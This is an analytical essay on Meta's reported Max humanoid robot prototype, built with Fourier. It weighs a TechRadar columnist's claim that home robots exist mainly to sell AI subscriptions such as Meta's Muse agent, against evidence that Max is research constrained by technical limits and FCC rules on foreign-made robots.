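# The argument that Meta's Max humanoid robot is a vehicle for AI subscriptions

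## What is known about Max and Muse

Max is the internal name of a humanoid robot that Meta reportedly built with the Chinese company Fourier in the summer of 2026. It is a prototype and is not for sale. Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out online tasks that people describe in ordinary language. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026.

The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push* made the robot public on 31 October 2026. Three days later, in TechRadar's *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse*, the columnist Lance Ulanoff argued that companies want robots in the home chiefly to bring in their AI services. Whether that is true of Meta depends on what Max is for. There is little evidence about this, and much of it is a phrase that a Meta executive reportedly used inside the company.

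### One article and its retellings

The Information attributed its account to "people familiar with the initiative" and placed Max within a growing effort at Meta to develop robots for people's homes. Reuters repeated the story but said it could not immediately verify it, and AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026) included that caveat. Outlets in at least six languages retold the story within three days. Because they all drew on the same article, their agreement on the robot's weight or chip is not independent confirmation. The retellings differ on Max's height. TechRadar gives 4.5 feet (about 1.37 m), while TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China's Fourier* (2026) and most others give about five feet (1.5 m), which is the safer figure.

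According to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026), Meta confirmed that it was working with Fourier, described the work as research and experimentation, and said it had no plan to sell the robots. When reporters from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Fourier about the robot, the company said any further updates would come through official channels. Liu and Tao (2026) noted in *Meta's reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* that Fourier had not formally confirmed the partnership.

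It is well established that the joint work exists, but the details of the robot are not well established. None of them is implausible, and Meta is not known to have disputed any.

| Matter | What is stated or reported | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work with Fourier | Internal research and experimentation | Meta confirms it; Fourier has not |
| Build time | About three months | Unnamed sources |
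| Size | About 1.5 m tall, about 48 kg (106 lb) | Unnamed sources |
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson Thor | Unnamed sources |
| Face and voice | A display that imitates human expressions; speakers in the chest | Unnamed sources |
| Hands | Five fingers, able to pick up small objects | Unnamed sources |
| First showing | To Meta employees, late August 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Max 2 | Work began in September 2026: new torso, better hands, a projector, extra sensors for stairs | Unnamed sources |
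| Eventual aim | A robot for consumers, with no launch date | Unnamed sources |
| Whether Max runs any part of Muse | Nothing reported | Unknown |
| Price, sale date, subscription | Nothing announced | Unknown |

Jetson Thor is a computer that Nvidia makes for robots so that they can run AI models on board instead of sending every camera image to a data centre and waiting for an answer. Its presence in Max reveals little about Meta's plans, because plenty of humanoid projects need something like it. The face display and speakers are a little more informative, since a robot that people are supposed to talk to at home might well benefit from facial expressions, while a warehouse robot has little need for them.

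The list of changes for Max 2 points the same way, though it is suggestive at best. Sensors for stairs would help the robot get around a house, but the projector has a less obvious use in housework. The Chinese business site TMTPost said in *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造"Muse物理化身* that it would let the robot present visual content. An assistant could use it to show the robot's owner a recipe or a calendar. However, engineers try things on prototypes and drop them, and a projector could have many uses unrelated to Muse.

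### Fourier, and what Meta brings

Meta built a humanoid robot in only three months mostly because of Fourier. Hintze reported in *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine* that the prototype uses Fourier's hardware together with the Nvidia chip, so Meta did not have to design the main components itself. Members of Meta's robotics team travelled to China for the work. Li-Chen Miller, the company's vice president of product for robotics, reportedly spent almost two months at Fourier's factory in Shanghai.

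Fourier began in that city in 2015 as a maker of rehabilitation robots, which help patients recover movement, and later turned to humanoids. Liu and Tao trace its humanoids from the GR-1 and GR-2 to the GR-3, which the company unveiled in August 2025 for companionship and assisted care. Earlier that year it had also released the N1, a humanoid whose design it opened to others. This background makes Fourier a natural partner for anyone who wants a robot that works close to people. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst whom Liu and Tao interviewed, credited it with mass-production experience and costs well below those of American rivals. The newspaper used the case to argue against separating the Chinese and American technology industries, so Chen's praise should be treated with some caution. Chen was also explaining a partnership that Fourier had not confirmed.

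The choice of a Chinese partner also creates a difficulty. Hintze notes that the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of communications equipment, has blocked connected robots from abroad over fears of data leaks and remote access. Such a rule affects a research prototype differently from a product for American homes.

Meta's own contribution is more in software. On 1 May 2026 it bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for robots. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the purchase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Meta said the startup specialises in robots that can understand, predict and adapt to human behaviour in complex, changing surroundings. Its founders, Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, and their staff joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division,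 to work closely with Meta Robotics Studio. If the reported dates are right, the build of Max began within weeks of the purchase. Meta has not disclosed what it paid or whether the startup's models run on Max.

Meta has also advertised robotics jobs in China. Liu and Tao found that it had recruited for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September 2026 and for a product design engineer for Robotics Studio in Shenzhen in October. The Shenzhen job covers hardware development from early design to mass production. This suggests that Meta may want to do more than experiment, although it is also a fairly standard description of a hardware engineer's work. Neither post has a known connection to Max. The advertisements show that Meta is building up a robotics supply operation in China, but not that it has decided to make Max, or any other robot, in quantity.

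### What Muse does

Muse looks like a text-message conversation. Users can give their agent a name and an avatar and choose how it talks to them. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can keep working on a task for a long time and take steps without a new instruction for each one. Most of what is known about how it works comes from Meta, as reported in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

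Muse does its work in Meta's data centres, and the user's phone mainly displays it. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, which is a computer that exists as software inside a larger one, with its own files and programs. If a user asks Muse for a restaurant table on Friday, the agent opens a web browser on its virtual machine, where the user can watch it, and looks for a free table. Before the agent can act on a connected service, a separate system called Sentinel checks the proposed action and can allow it, block it, or send it to the user for approval.

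Sentinel's permissions can be narrow. A user might let Muse read a mailbox but not send from it, allow one purchase, or grant access for a limited time. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask for approval at every small step, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta may use what people ask its models unless they turn this off. The company was working on a confidential version that would prevent even Meta from seeing into the virtual machine.

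The agent's usefulness depends on which devices and services it works with. At launch it worked on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and support for Meta's glasses was planned. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Meta's new gadget puts an AI agent in your palm* that it connects to Gmail, Ticketmaster, the shopping platform Shopify and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. Resy, another restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Muse has a free tier and two paid tiers, at $20 and $100 a month.

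Meta also uses the name Muse for AI models, which causes some confusion. A model is a trained system that takes in text or images and produces an answer. The Muse agent is a product Meta built around such models, and it includes the virtual machine, the browser, Sentinel, and the user's account with its connections. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads development of the models.

The difference between a Muse model and the Muse agent is large for a robot. Meta could build a Muse model into a robot as a component, and the owner would never need to sign up for anything. A robot with the Muse agent would come with an account and a computer in Meta's cloud, which costs money to run for as long as the robot is in use. The case for subscriptions is therefore far easier to make about a robot with the agent than about one with only a model.

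### "A physical embodiment of Muse"

That is why a remark attributed to Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has drawn so much attention. He reportedly described humanoid robots inside the company as a "physical embodiment" of Muse. The Information reported the remark, citing unnamed sources. Meta's statement about Fourier, as others have reported it, neither confirms nor denies it.

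It is not quite certain who said these words. TMTPost and Hintze both credit Bosworth, as does Langerman (2026), in *מטא בנתה רובוט דמוי אדם עם חברה סינית*. A Japanese account, BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026), attributes them to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and calls Muse an AI model, where the others refer to the agent. None of the others supports it on either point, and it is probably wrong on both. The second discrepancy matters more because, in the majority version, the product with the accounts and paid tiers is the one that gets a body.

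According to TMTPost, the robot would let Muse carry out physical tasks in the home. At present, Muse can order groceries but cannot put them away. With a robot, it could do both in response to the same request.

Nobody has reported how Meta would build this, but the known parts suggest splitting the work between the robot and the cloud. Software on the robot has to handle balance, because a robot that starts to fall must correct itself in a fraction of a second, too fast to wait for a distant data centre. TMTPost does mention a separate software platform for controlling Max's movements. Slower tasks, such as understanding a request, checking the calendar and deciding what to do next, could stay in the cloud, where Muse already does them. This is an inference from the hardware and from how Muse works today. Meta might equally run the whole system on the robot, which would make the link to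 a paid service much weaker.

The permissions would also need rethinking. A program can enforce a clear rule such as "Read my mail but do not send any." An equivalent rule is harder to define for a machine that can pick up a glass or a kitchen knife, and a mistake with either would be even harder to undo.

The remark fits what Bosworth has since said in public. In December 2026, when Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device for talking to the agent, went on sale, he said he was open to a phone-like device for Muse and saw potential for it on smartwatches and dedicated home devices, according to *Meta says Muse could expand to watches and a phone-like device* (Horne, 2026). *Meta won't rule out a phone-like device for Muse AI* (Shanklin, 2026) describes a company that increasingly sees Muse as the centre of a group of devices. A humanoid would be a very strange and expensive addition to that group,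 but it would follow the same idea of making one agent available through many devices. This makes the reported remark easier to believe, but it is still not a product plan, and *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot* (Pal, 2026) judged a launch in people's homes to be far off.

The accounts also differ in a small but important point of wording. Hintze and Langerman both report Bosworth calling humanoids in general a *possible* embodiment of Muse, which commits Meta to nothing. In Ulanoff's column, Max itself "will be" the embodiment. Ulanoff treats the phrase as the plainest explanation yet of why Meta, Tesla, Figure and others are racing to put robots into homes, and bases the case about AI services on it.

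## The argument that home robots are a way to sell AI subscriptions

Ulanoff is TechRadar's editor at large, and the column is an opinion piece. He compares home robots to the Trojan horse, arguing that people will bring one home for help with the housework and find that they have also taken in an AI service they would otherwise have turned down. They will then keep paying for it.

This argument is both a prediction that owners will pay a monthly fee and an accusation that companies are building the robots in order to charge it. A price list could settle whether there is a fee, but only plans or statements from inside the companies could settle the question of motive.

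### The steps

Ulanoff states the first three steps below in TechRadar and implies the fourth by calling the robots Trojan horses. The last two are reconstructed from the headline's phrase about how readers "end up paying" and the subtitle's reference to a "hidden cost".

1. Technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.
2. To justify that spending, they need consumers to adopt AI.
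3. AI systems are increasingly unpopular, so many consumers will not adopt them willingly.
4. A robot that helps around the house is welcome where another chatbot is not.
5. The robot cannot do its work without an AI service that its maker runs.
6. The owner therefore has to keep paying for the service, most likely every month.

Few people would dispute that the companies are spending the money, but it is less clear that they need consumers as "desperately" as Ulanoff writes. Fortune's *Meta prepares to join the cloud infrastructure fray* (2026) covered Meta's plans to enter the cloud business by renting out computing capacity. That would earn money from other businesses whether or not anyone wants a household assistant. At the time, advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue.

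Muse's early popularity is in tension with the claim that AI is increasingly unpopular. About two weeks after the launch, Pearl (2026) noted in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* that the agent had topped the iPhone download chart in the United States. Pearl took this as a sign of at least curiosity, which seems about right, since people who tell pollsters they dislike AI may still try a free app. But if Meta's agent can top the chart as an ordinary app, the company has less need to use a robot to get it into homes.

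Ulanoff's best reply would be that Muse's download ranking does not show how many people move from the free tier to a paid one. Most people may not find an agent that occasionally makes restaurant reservations worth $20 a month, but they might pay that for a robot that also clears the dishes at home.

The argument's most doubtful step is the claim that people would welcome a robot more readily than a chatbot. A robot can do chores, which early coverage such as *Meta reportedly built a humanoid robot prototype that can do household chores* (Chen, 2026) put in the headline, but it can also walk into a bedroom. When Bloomberg reported on Meta's earlier plans for home robots, SlashGear's *After Facebook, Would You Trust A Meta-Powered Humanoid Robot In Your Home?* brought up the company's privacy record, including a $5 billion penalty in the United States and a $1.3 billion fine in Europe. Anyone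 who shares that worry would distrust the robot itself, regardless of any subscription it was meant to sell.

Some people do want a humanoid. *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people have ordered Neo, a $20,000 robot from 1X. That is a real market of enthusiasts, but it is far too small to justify hundreds of billions of dollars.

Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* describes a version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that cost $2,899.99 and relied on the cloud for part of its computing and memory. Sony required owners to have a cloud subscription. The first three years were free, and Sony had not announced what it would charge afterwards. The subscription makes sense because servers cost money to run, and the cost grows with the number of dogs. Meta would face the same kind of cost, presumably a much larger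 one, with a humanoid that relied on the Muse agent.

Max does not have to work that way if Meta gives it only a Muse model. Meta might still require an account, because a company can make a device depend on a service for commercial reasons even when there is no technical need.

Meta would not have to charge owners a monthly fee just because the robot costs money to run. It could include some years of service in the purchase price, or offer a free tier as it already does on phones. It is plausible that owners would have to keep paying for a service the robot needs, mainly because companies so often charge that way.

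Ulanoff's conclusion also doesn't follow from the last step. Even if every home robot came with a subscription, that would show only that the makers earn money from subscriptions, not that they built the robots in order to sell them. A printer company may sell printers in order to sell ink, but a car company that also sells servicing mostly wants to sell cars. The owner of a $20,000 robot would have to pay for Muse's $20-a-month tier for 83 years before the fees matched the purchase price, or for the $100 tier for almost 17. These figures compare revenue, and a humanoid costs a lot to build, so the service could still bring in most of the profit. But at today's prices a home robot looks more like the car than the printer. That would change if companies began to sell robots at or below cost.

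### A case against an industry

Most of Ulanoff's argument in TechRadar applies to other companies' home robots as well as Meta's. He remarks that the description of Max would fit almost any consumer humanoid, and he names Tesla, Unitree, Figure, Boston Dynamics and 1X (written "X1") alongside Meta as companies racing to get robots into homes. He thinks these companies and their AI developer partners all need consumers to take up AI.

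Meta is the clearest case because it develops AI models, runs data centres, sells an agent with paid tiers and now has a robot prototype. Bosworth's reported phrase connects the agent to the robot. A company that only made robots would have to develop its own AI or buy it from a supplier, with whom it would have to share any fee.

The argument applies better to some of the other companies than to others. Newcomer's *The humanoid robot delusion* reports that Figure has raised more than a billion dollars from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. All three gain when people use more AI, so their investment looks like the sort of partnership Ulanoff has in mind. But OpenAI's investment does not show that Figure's robots will include OpenAI's services.

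Tesla may have a simpler plan, which is to make its money from the robots themselves, given how many it wants to build. Shah reports that the company has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid, Optimus, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, hopes to produce a million a year.

Of the companies listed in the November column, Boston Dynamics fits the argument worst. In an earlier TechRadar column, *Robots in 2026*, Ulanoff wrote that it had never tried to sell its robots to consumers. He expected it to be years before the company sold Atlas, its humanoid, to anyone except researchers. Its plans may have changed, but it is more likely that the list was imprecise.

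The wider pattern has some support outside robotics. Fortune covered a report that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had shown investors a prototype phone meant to make its AI services easier to use. The reasoning would be the same as in Ulanoff's argument about the robot: a company that makes the device can put its own AI in front of the user. Fortune also noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all tried to make phones and been humbled. The strategy is common enough to be believable, but companies that try it often fail.

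### Three claims in one metaphor

Calling the robot a Trojan horse combines three claims: that it is an entry point for a service, that the buyer cannot see the recurring cost, and that the fees fund spending on data centres, chips and other equipment for AI. Each claim can be true without the others, so people who argue about the metaphor can easily be arguing about different claims.

The entry-point claim has the best support. Bosworth's reported remark and Muse Charm both fit it. But an entry point isn't secret in itself. Most people who buy a games console know that it will lead them to an online shop. If Ulanoff meant only this, "Trojan horse" would be an exaggerated name for an ordinary business practice.

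The name fits only if a company conceals the fee. Max has no price, so Meta currently has no fee to disclose or hide. The plain version of the claim fails elsewhere in the industry, since 1X openly offers Neo for $20,000 or about $500 a month, as Newcomer reported.

The claim that a subscription is a "hidden cost" is probably most defensible if it means that buyers can't know the total they will pay, even when the monthly price is on the maker's website. Aibo's owners knew from the start that they would need a subscription after three years, but they could not know what it would cost. A humanoid's owner could face that uncertainty for as long as the robot lasts, because the maker can raise the fee or move a useful feature to a more expensive tier. However, almost anything that comes with a subscription has a hidden cost in this sense.

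Other critics have raised a privacy concern that would apply even if the buyer paid no monthly fee. *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger* (2026) warned that a person might be watching through a household robot's cameras, and that the maker disclosed this in the fine print. The likely reason is teleoperation, in which a remote operator controls the robot and sees through its cameras.

The claim about funding is the most ambitious of the three. According to the headline of Ulanoff's TechRadar column, readers will "end up paying for the robot and AI revolution". In the opening, Ulanoff writes only that companies need people to adopt AI in order to "justify" what they are spending, which is a much weaker claim. If ten million households used a robot's AI every day on a free plan, the maker could show its investors that demand was real, and they might agree to pay for the next data centre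 even though no household had paid a fee.

For subscriptions to pay for the buildout, the fees left after the cost of running the service would have to be significant next to hundreds of billions of dollars. That is much harder than helping to justify the spending. Editors often write headlines, so it is fairer to hold Ulanoff to this weaker claim. It is also harder to refute, since almost any popular AI product would help to justify the spending to some degree.

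Real cases show that one of the three claims can be true when another is false. 1X publishes Neo's monthly price, so it could use the robot as an entry point without hiding anything. Aibo's owners could not see what they would eventually pay, but it is implausible that robot dogs were financing a worldwide expansion of data centres. Someone who pays $20 a month for Muse on a phone already contributes a little to Meta's AI spending, without a robot or a hidden price. If Meta sold a robot with a Muse plan and printed the monthly price on the box, that would confirm that the robot was an entry point and largely refute the charge of concealment.

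### Who else makes the argument

Ulanoff raised other objections to home robots in earlier columns. In *Robots in 2026* he doubted that humanoids would have the skill for housework and expected few people to pay $20,000 for one. He also described an Optimus that reached up as if to take off headphones and then fell over. This suggested to him that a human operator had been controlling it through a headset and had just taken the headset off. He predicted that people who did buy a humanoid would soon leave it in a closet.

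Brian Heater of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, told Ulanoff that robots lack skill partly because developers have too little data to train them on. Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing, and developers have nothing comparable for teaching a robot to handle objects.

Ulanoff's objection in June 2026 was about safety. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) responded to a video in which a humanoid accidentally kicked a child in the chest. A month later, in *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry* (Ulanoff, 2026), he was more hopeful about Isaac 1, Weave Robotics' legless laundry-folding robot. The main cost discussed in that article was the $7,999 purchase price.

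Ulanoff made the argument about AI services in November, after the report of Bosworth's remark. It is consistent with his earlier writing, since he can believe both that companies want robots to carry their AI and that the robots are not much good yet. But a robot that sits in a closet does not get anyone to use an AI service, so the November argument has to be about better robots than the ones he described at the start of the year, and nobody knows when those will arrive.

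The closest match to Ulanoff's argument is a Turkish article from early November, Webtekno's *Meta, Yeni Bir İnsansı Robot Üzerinde Çalışıyor*. The title continues with a question about whether the robot will be a new servant or a billion-dollar trap. According to Webtekno, Meta plans to tie consumers to monthly subscriptions and so make them finance the AI revolution. This goes further than the opening of Ulanoff's column because it presents the subscriptions as Meta's aim, and Meta has announced no such plan. The phrase "AI revolution" and the idea that consumers will pay for it both appear in TechRadar's headline, so Webtekno was most likely retelling the column rather than offering an independent opinion.

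Shah's essay of 17 November is clearly independent, but it makes a different argument. Shah, whose books AI companies used as training data without permission, argues that the industry set out to dominate the online world and now intends to dominate the physical one. Her main objection is that a machine that cooks, serves meals and walks the dog would replace dealings between people, which build the trust she thinks societies depend on. This objection would apply even if the robot were free. Shah also expects the project to fail, whereas Ulanoff's warning matters only if the robots sell.

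The two writers reason in a similar way. Shah is unconvinced by the industry's stated purpose, which is to relieve a shortage of workers. She cites a BBC podcast that looked into the often-repeated figure of 50 million missing workers and found that it describes a mismatch between jobs and the people willing to do them, which better pay and training could address. She concludes that the real motive is a Silicon Valley fantasy of creating a new species of machine. Ulanoff doubts that the purpose is to help around the home and concludes that companies need AI customers. Doubts about a stated purpose are a reason to look for another one, but they do not show which it is. Much the same facts about the race to build humanoids would fit either explanation, as well as the more ordinary one that companies expect to make money by selling robots.

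Other commentary from those weeks covered different topics. In *What's happening with humanoid domestic robots?*, published the day before Ulanoff's column, Wallis (2026) complained that reliable information was lacking and advised readers to trust nothing without proof. In *Meta's Max brings the 'Rosie the Robot' dream closer*, Sandle (2026) discussed whether a robot could understand a home well enough not to trip over the laundry basket.

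Ulanoff's column is therefore almost the only independent support for the subscription argument as applied to Max, though others may have made the same case elsewhere. Bug.hr's *Meta u tajnosti razvila humanoidnog robota za kućanske poslove*, a Croatian report, interpreted Max more simply, as a sign that Meta has ambitions in the AI hardware market, in which case the robot itself could be the product.

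## The reply that Max is research and far from sale

Meta would have to sell the robot before it could earn money from either the robot itself or a service that comes with it, and Meta says it has no plan to sell it. If Meta is leaving nothing out, Ulanoff is describing how people will pay for a product that may never be sold.

### What Meta has ruled out

Meta gave its statement to The Information, and most readers have read it second-hand. In the fullest retelling, by BigGo ファイナンス, Meta said that its work with Fourier was for internal research and experimentation, that it had no plan to sell the result, and that it had not set a launch date. The same article opens with a looser version, in which Meta has not decided on a sales plan or a date. Further down, Meta rules out only the sale of the prototype. Tamindir's Turkish report, *Meta İnsansı Robotunu Çinli Fourier ile Yapmış*, also applies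 the denial to the prototype.

These differences may be no more than loose paraphrase, but they affect whether the reply answers Ulanoff. Companies rarely sell their prototypes, so a promise not to sell Max would be almost no evidence about whether Meta will sell a robot. A statement that Meta had no plan for any home robot would answer him. The narrower reading seems more likely, and even the broader one covers only Meta's present plans.

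According to TMTPost, people familiar with the project say its eventual goal is a finished consumer product, with no timetable. This does not contradict Meta. A drug company testing a compound in mice can truthfully say it has no plan to sell that compound, even if its researchers hope to sell something like it in ten years.

Meta itself linked research to consumers in February 2025, when Bosworth told staff in a memo about a new robotics group within Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses. Silicon UK's *Meta Looks To Develop AI-Powered Humanoid Robots* reported that the group would focus on research and development involving "consumer humanoid robots". Max looks like what such a group would produce, because Meta built it quickly, showed it to employees and began a second version within weeks.

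The companies have said very little else. On 2 November, *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Fourier's founder and chief executive, Gu Jie, had declined to comment for the time being and that Meta had not publicly confirmed the partnership. The second point is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement, which it gave only in answer to a news outlet's questions, unless "publicly" means in an announcement.

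Pal, writing in Digital Trends the same day, described Meta as exploring how to bring Muse into homes but did not expect a household launch soon. BigGo ファイナンス told investors to expect little short-term financial effect and said Meta sees humanoids less as a near-term consumer product than as a possible extension of its agent. Meta will not be charging anyone for Max in the next few months, and Ulanoff does not claim that it will.

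### Picking up a glass of water

Even if Meta firmly decided to sell home robots, it would still have to build one worth buying. In a September 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, which PhoneArena covered, Bosworth said that hardware was hard but that software was holding robots back. Humanoids could already walk and do backflips, but they struggled to lift a glass of water or fish keys out of someone's pocket.

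Picking up a glass is in one respect harder than a backflip, though the backflip looks far more impressive. In a backflip, the robot's limbs do not change shape between attempts, and the floor stays where it is. A glass may be a different shape from the last one, slippery when wet, and hard for a camera to see because it is transparent. The robot has to grip it tightly enough not to drop it but not so tightly that it breaks. People do this largely by feel, tightening their fingers when the glass starts to slip. Getting keys out of a pocket is harder still, because the hand has to find them by touch alone.

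A robot would need to do something similar, with its fingers sensing contact and its software adjusting the grip many times a second. Bosworth said there was no such "sensor loop" for these tasks, so Meta would have to build a data set for them. Brian Heater described the same shortage of training data to Ulanoff. Bosworth's team was working with Meta's superintelligence lab on a "world model", software that can simulate what happens when a hand moves.

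Besides grasping, housework requires a robot to recognise objects accurately and find its way through surroundings that keep changing, according to a Ukrainian report, Internetua's *Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026). Engineers can keep everything around a factory robot in its place, but in a home somebody moves a chair or leaves a bag on the stairs. Sandle's example of a robot tripping over the laundry basket is a good one because the robot may have put the basket there itself while doing the laundry.

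A humanoid is harder to make safe around people than many other machines. An industrial arm can stop when someone comes too close, but a two-legged robot that cuts its power falls over, and Max weighs about 48 kg. On stairs, it could fall on someone below. According to the Ukrainian report, Max can recognise gestures from up to three metres away and voices from up to five. That would help it notice people, but it would also have to keep its feet out of a toddler's way. The humanoid in the video Ulanoff wrote about in June kicked a child by accident, and accidents like that are probably the more likely danger in a family home.

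The better hands and stair sensors reported for Max 2 would address some of these problems. They suggest that the first version was weak in both areas, though they could simply be the next improvements the engineers had planned.

It is much harder to say how well home robots work without human help. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that it succeeded at least once. Viewers cannot tell how many attempts failed, whether the robot had practised in that kitchen, or whether a person was steering it, as 1X's operators sometimes do with Neo. A more useful measure would be the share of attempts a robot completes without help in unfamiliar homes.

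That share has to be very high, because chores have many steps. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 pick-ups and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will clear the table without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per pick-up, that rises to about 82%, which still means a mishap roughly every fifth or sixth dinner. These numbers are invented, but they show why a robot can look good in a short video and still be a nuisance to own.

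BigGo ファイナンス and TMTPost both describe Max's hands, but neither gives a success rate for anything Max does with them. Ulanoff's columns describe a falling Optimus and a kicked child, but neither these mishaps nor a polished demonstration can show how often robots fail. Wallis's advice to trust nothing without proof therefore applies equally to people who think home robots are hopeless and people who want to buy one.

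A comparison with Weave Robotics' Isaac 1 may be more revealing than the videos. Weave built Isaac 1 without legs, which avoids the problems of balance and stairs, and designed it for laundry, which removes most of the variety in what it has to handle. A company that wants to sell a home robot in 2026 has good reason to accept those limits. Meta chose to build a harder machine, which makes more sense for research than for a product it wants to ship soon.

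But Bosworth's account is more than a year old, and he was describing a software problem. Software problems can be solved quickly, and a maker can send an improvement to all its robots at once. Meta has since bought Assured Robot Intelligence, a purchase that Bloomberg Government described as part of a major initiative to build humanoid technology. The technical evidence is a good reason to doubt that Max is nearly ready, but a poor guide to how many years Meta will need.

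### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

Even a robot that worked perfectly would need permission to go on sale in the US. Seyfferth (2026), in *Meta soll mit dem chinesischen Start-up Fourier einen humanoiden Roboter gebaut haben*, mentioned the US ban on foreign robots on the day Max was first reported. The ban is a more definite obstacle than the technical ones because the rule and its exceptions are public.

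The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) extended the list to foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately. New models in this category cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States.

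According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot add to the list on its own initiative and must carry out what national security agencies determine. People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorised earlier. The restriction also does not apply to sales to the federal government, which is a little odd for a national security measure.

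The definition covers machines that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). They must also have a sensor, software that controls functions such as movement or data collection, and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is slow for home internet. The definition mentions humanoids, and Max weighs about 24 times the minimum. A robot with no network connection would fall outside the rule, but one that carried the Muse agent would need a connection to reach Meta's data centres. The restriction therefore covers the kind of robot that best fits Ulanoff's argument.

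Much of the reasoning behind the rule concerns robots in homes. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the rule covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the definition. It also describes incidents that officials cited. In one, a flaw discovered in early 2026 gave outsiders access to live camera feeds, microphones and home maps from thousands of household robots. In another, an attacker could take over a robot and look for others nearby. An American-made robot could have the same flaws, but the rule would not block it.

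The FCC identifies the robots by where they are produced, regardless of whether the company is American, like Meta, or Chinese, like Fourier. A robot that Fourier built in Shanghai could not go on general sale in the United States without the Department of War's approval. A robot that Fourier only helped to design could be sold without that approval if Meta made it in the United States from mostly American parts.

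| Route | What it requires | What it would mean for a robot developed with Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier authorisation | FCC approval before 28 July 2026 | Almost certainly no help, since Meta first showed Max to staff a month later |
| Domestic manufacture | Production in the US, with US components above 65% of component cost | Meta would probably have to replace most of Fourier's hardware |
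| Conditional Approval | A decision by the Department of War | Possible, but Meta would need a plan to make the robot in the US |
| Research import | An exception for devices used in research and development | Could suit a prototype, but not a robot for sale to households |

The 65% threshold rises in 2029. Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) and Cooley give the new figure as 75%, while K&L Gates gives 70%. Max would fall far short of any of these thresholds if most of its body came from Fourier. If Meta replaced that body, it would lose much of what made Fourier attractive, which was speed and cheap Chinese production.

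Conditional Approval is a slow way around this. Cooley says applicants should be ready to provide the country of origin of every component, a schedule and budget for moving production to the United States, and quarterly progress updates. K&L Gates warns that earlier additions to the list led to backlogs and that a delay could keep a product off the market for months.

The law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that organisations may still be able to import unauthorised robots for research and development under exceptions in the FCC's rules. The current limit is 4,000 units, and the FCC has proposed cutting it to 40. That would be enough for a laboratory but not for a company that wanted to test robots in a few hundred American homes, so the proposal would make it harder to turn research into a product even before the company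 tried to sell any.

Meta and Fourier began work on Max 2 in September, more than a month after the restriction took effect. This fits Meta's claim that the work is research, since the restriction is much less of a problem for a prototype. But Meta could also be planning to learn from Fourier now and manufacture in the United States later, or to sell first in other countries. The restriction could also change. The FCC revised its entry for power inverters within a month of adding it, although Crowell reports that the definition for robots stayed the same. The restriction makes it very unlikely that Americans will soon be able to buy something like the present Max, but it has much less bearing on what Meta might sell in five years.

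### Judging Meta by its aims

A reader could accept all of this and still side with Ulanoff. Investors often judge a startup's business model before it has a product. Objecting to monthly fees is also more useful before a company has designed a robot around them. If Meta's aims are clear enough, people can reasonably criticize them before Max has a launch date.

Some of those aims have been fairly clear since the 2025 memo. Silicon UK described a plan to invest heavily in robots for household tasks and to create an AI platform for the physical world. GZERO Media's *Meta's next AI goal* reported that Llama, Meta's family of AI models, would power the robots. Over the long term, Meta wanted to sell to consumers and to supply AI, sensors and software for robots made by other companies. Meta wanted its AI in household robots well before Bosworth reportedly called humanoids an embodiment of Muse,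 so the claim that a robot would be an entry point for Meta's AI does not depend on that phrase.

Ulanoff's case is much weaker on the monthly fee. A company that wants its AI in people's homes might charge them for it, give it away, or collect payment from other robot makers. Max is still a prototype, which is a real problem for Ulanoff here, because the evidence that would show which of these Meta plans to do usually arrives with a product: a price, terms of service, and a list of what stops working when the owner stops paying.

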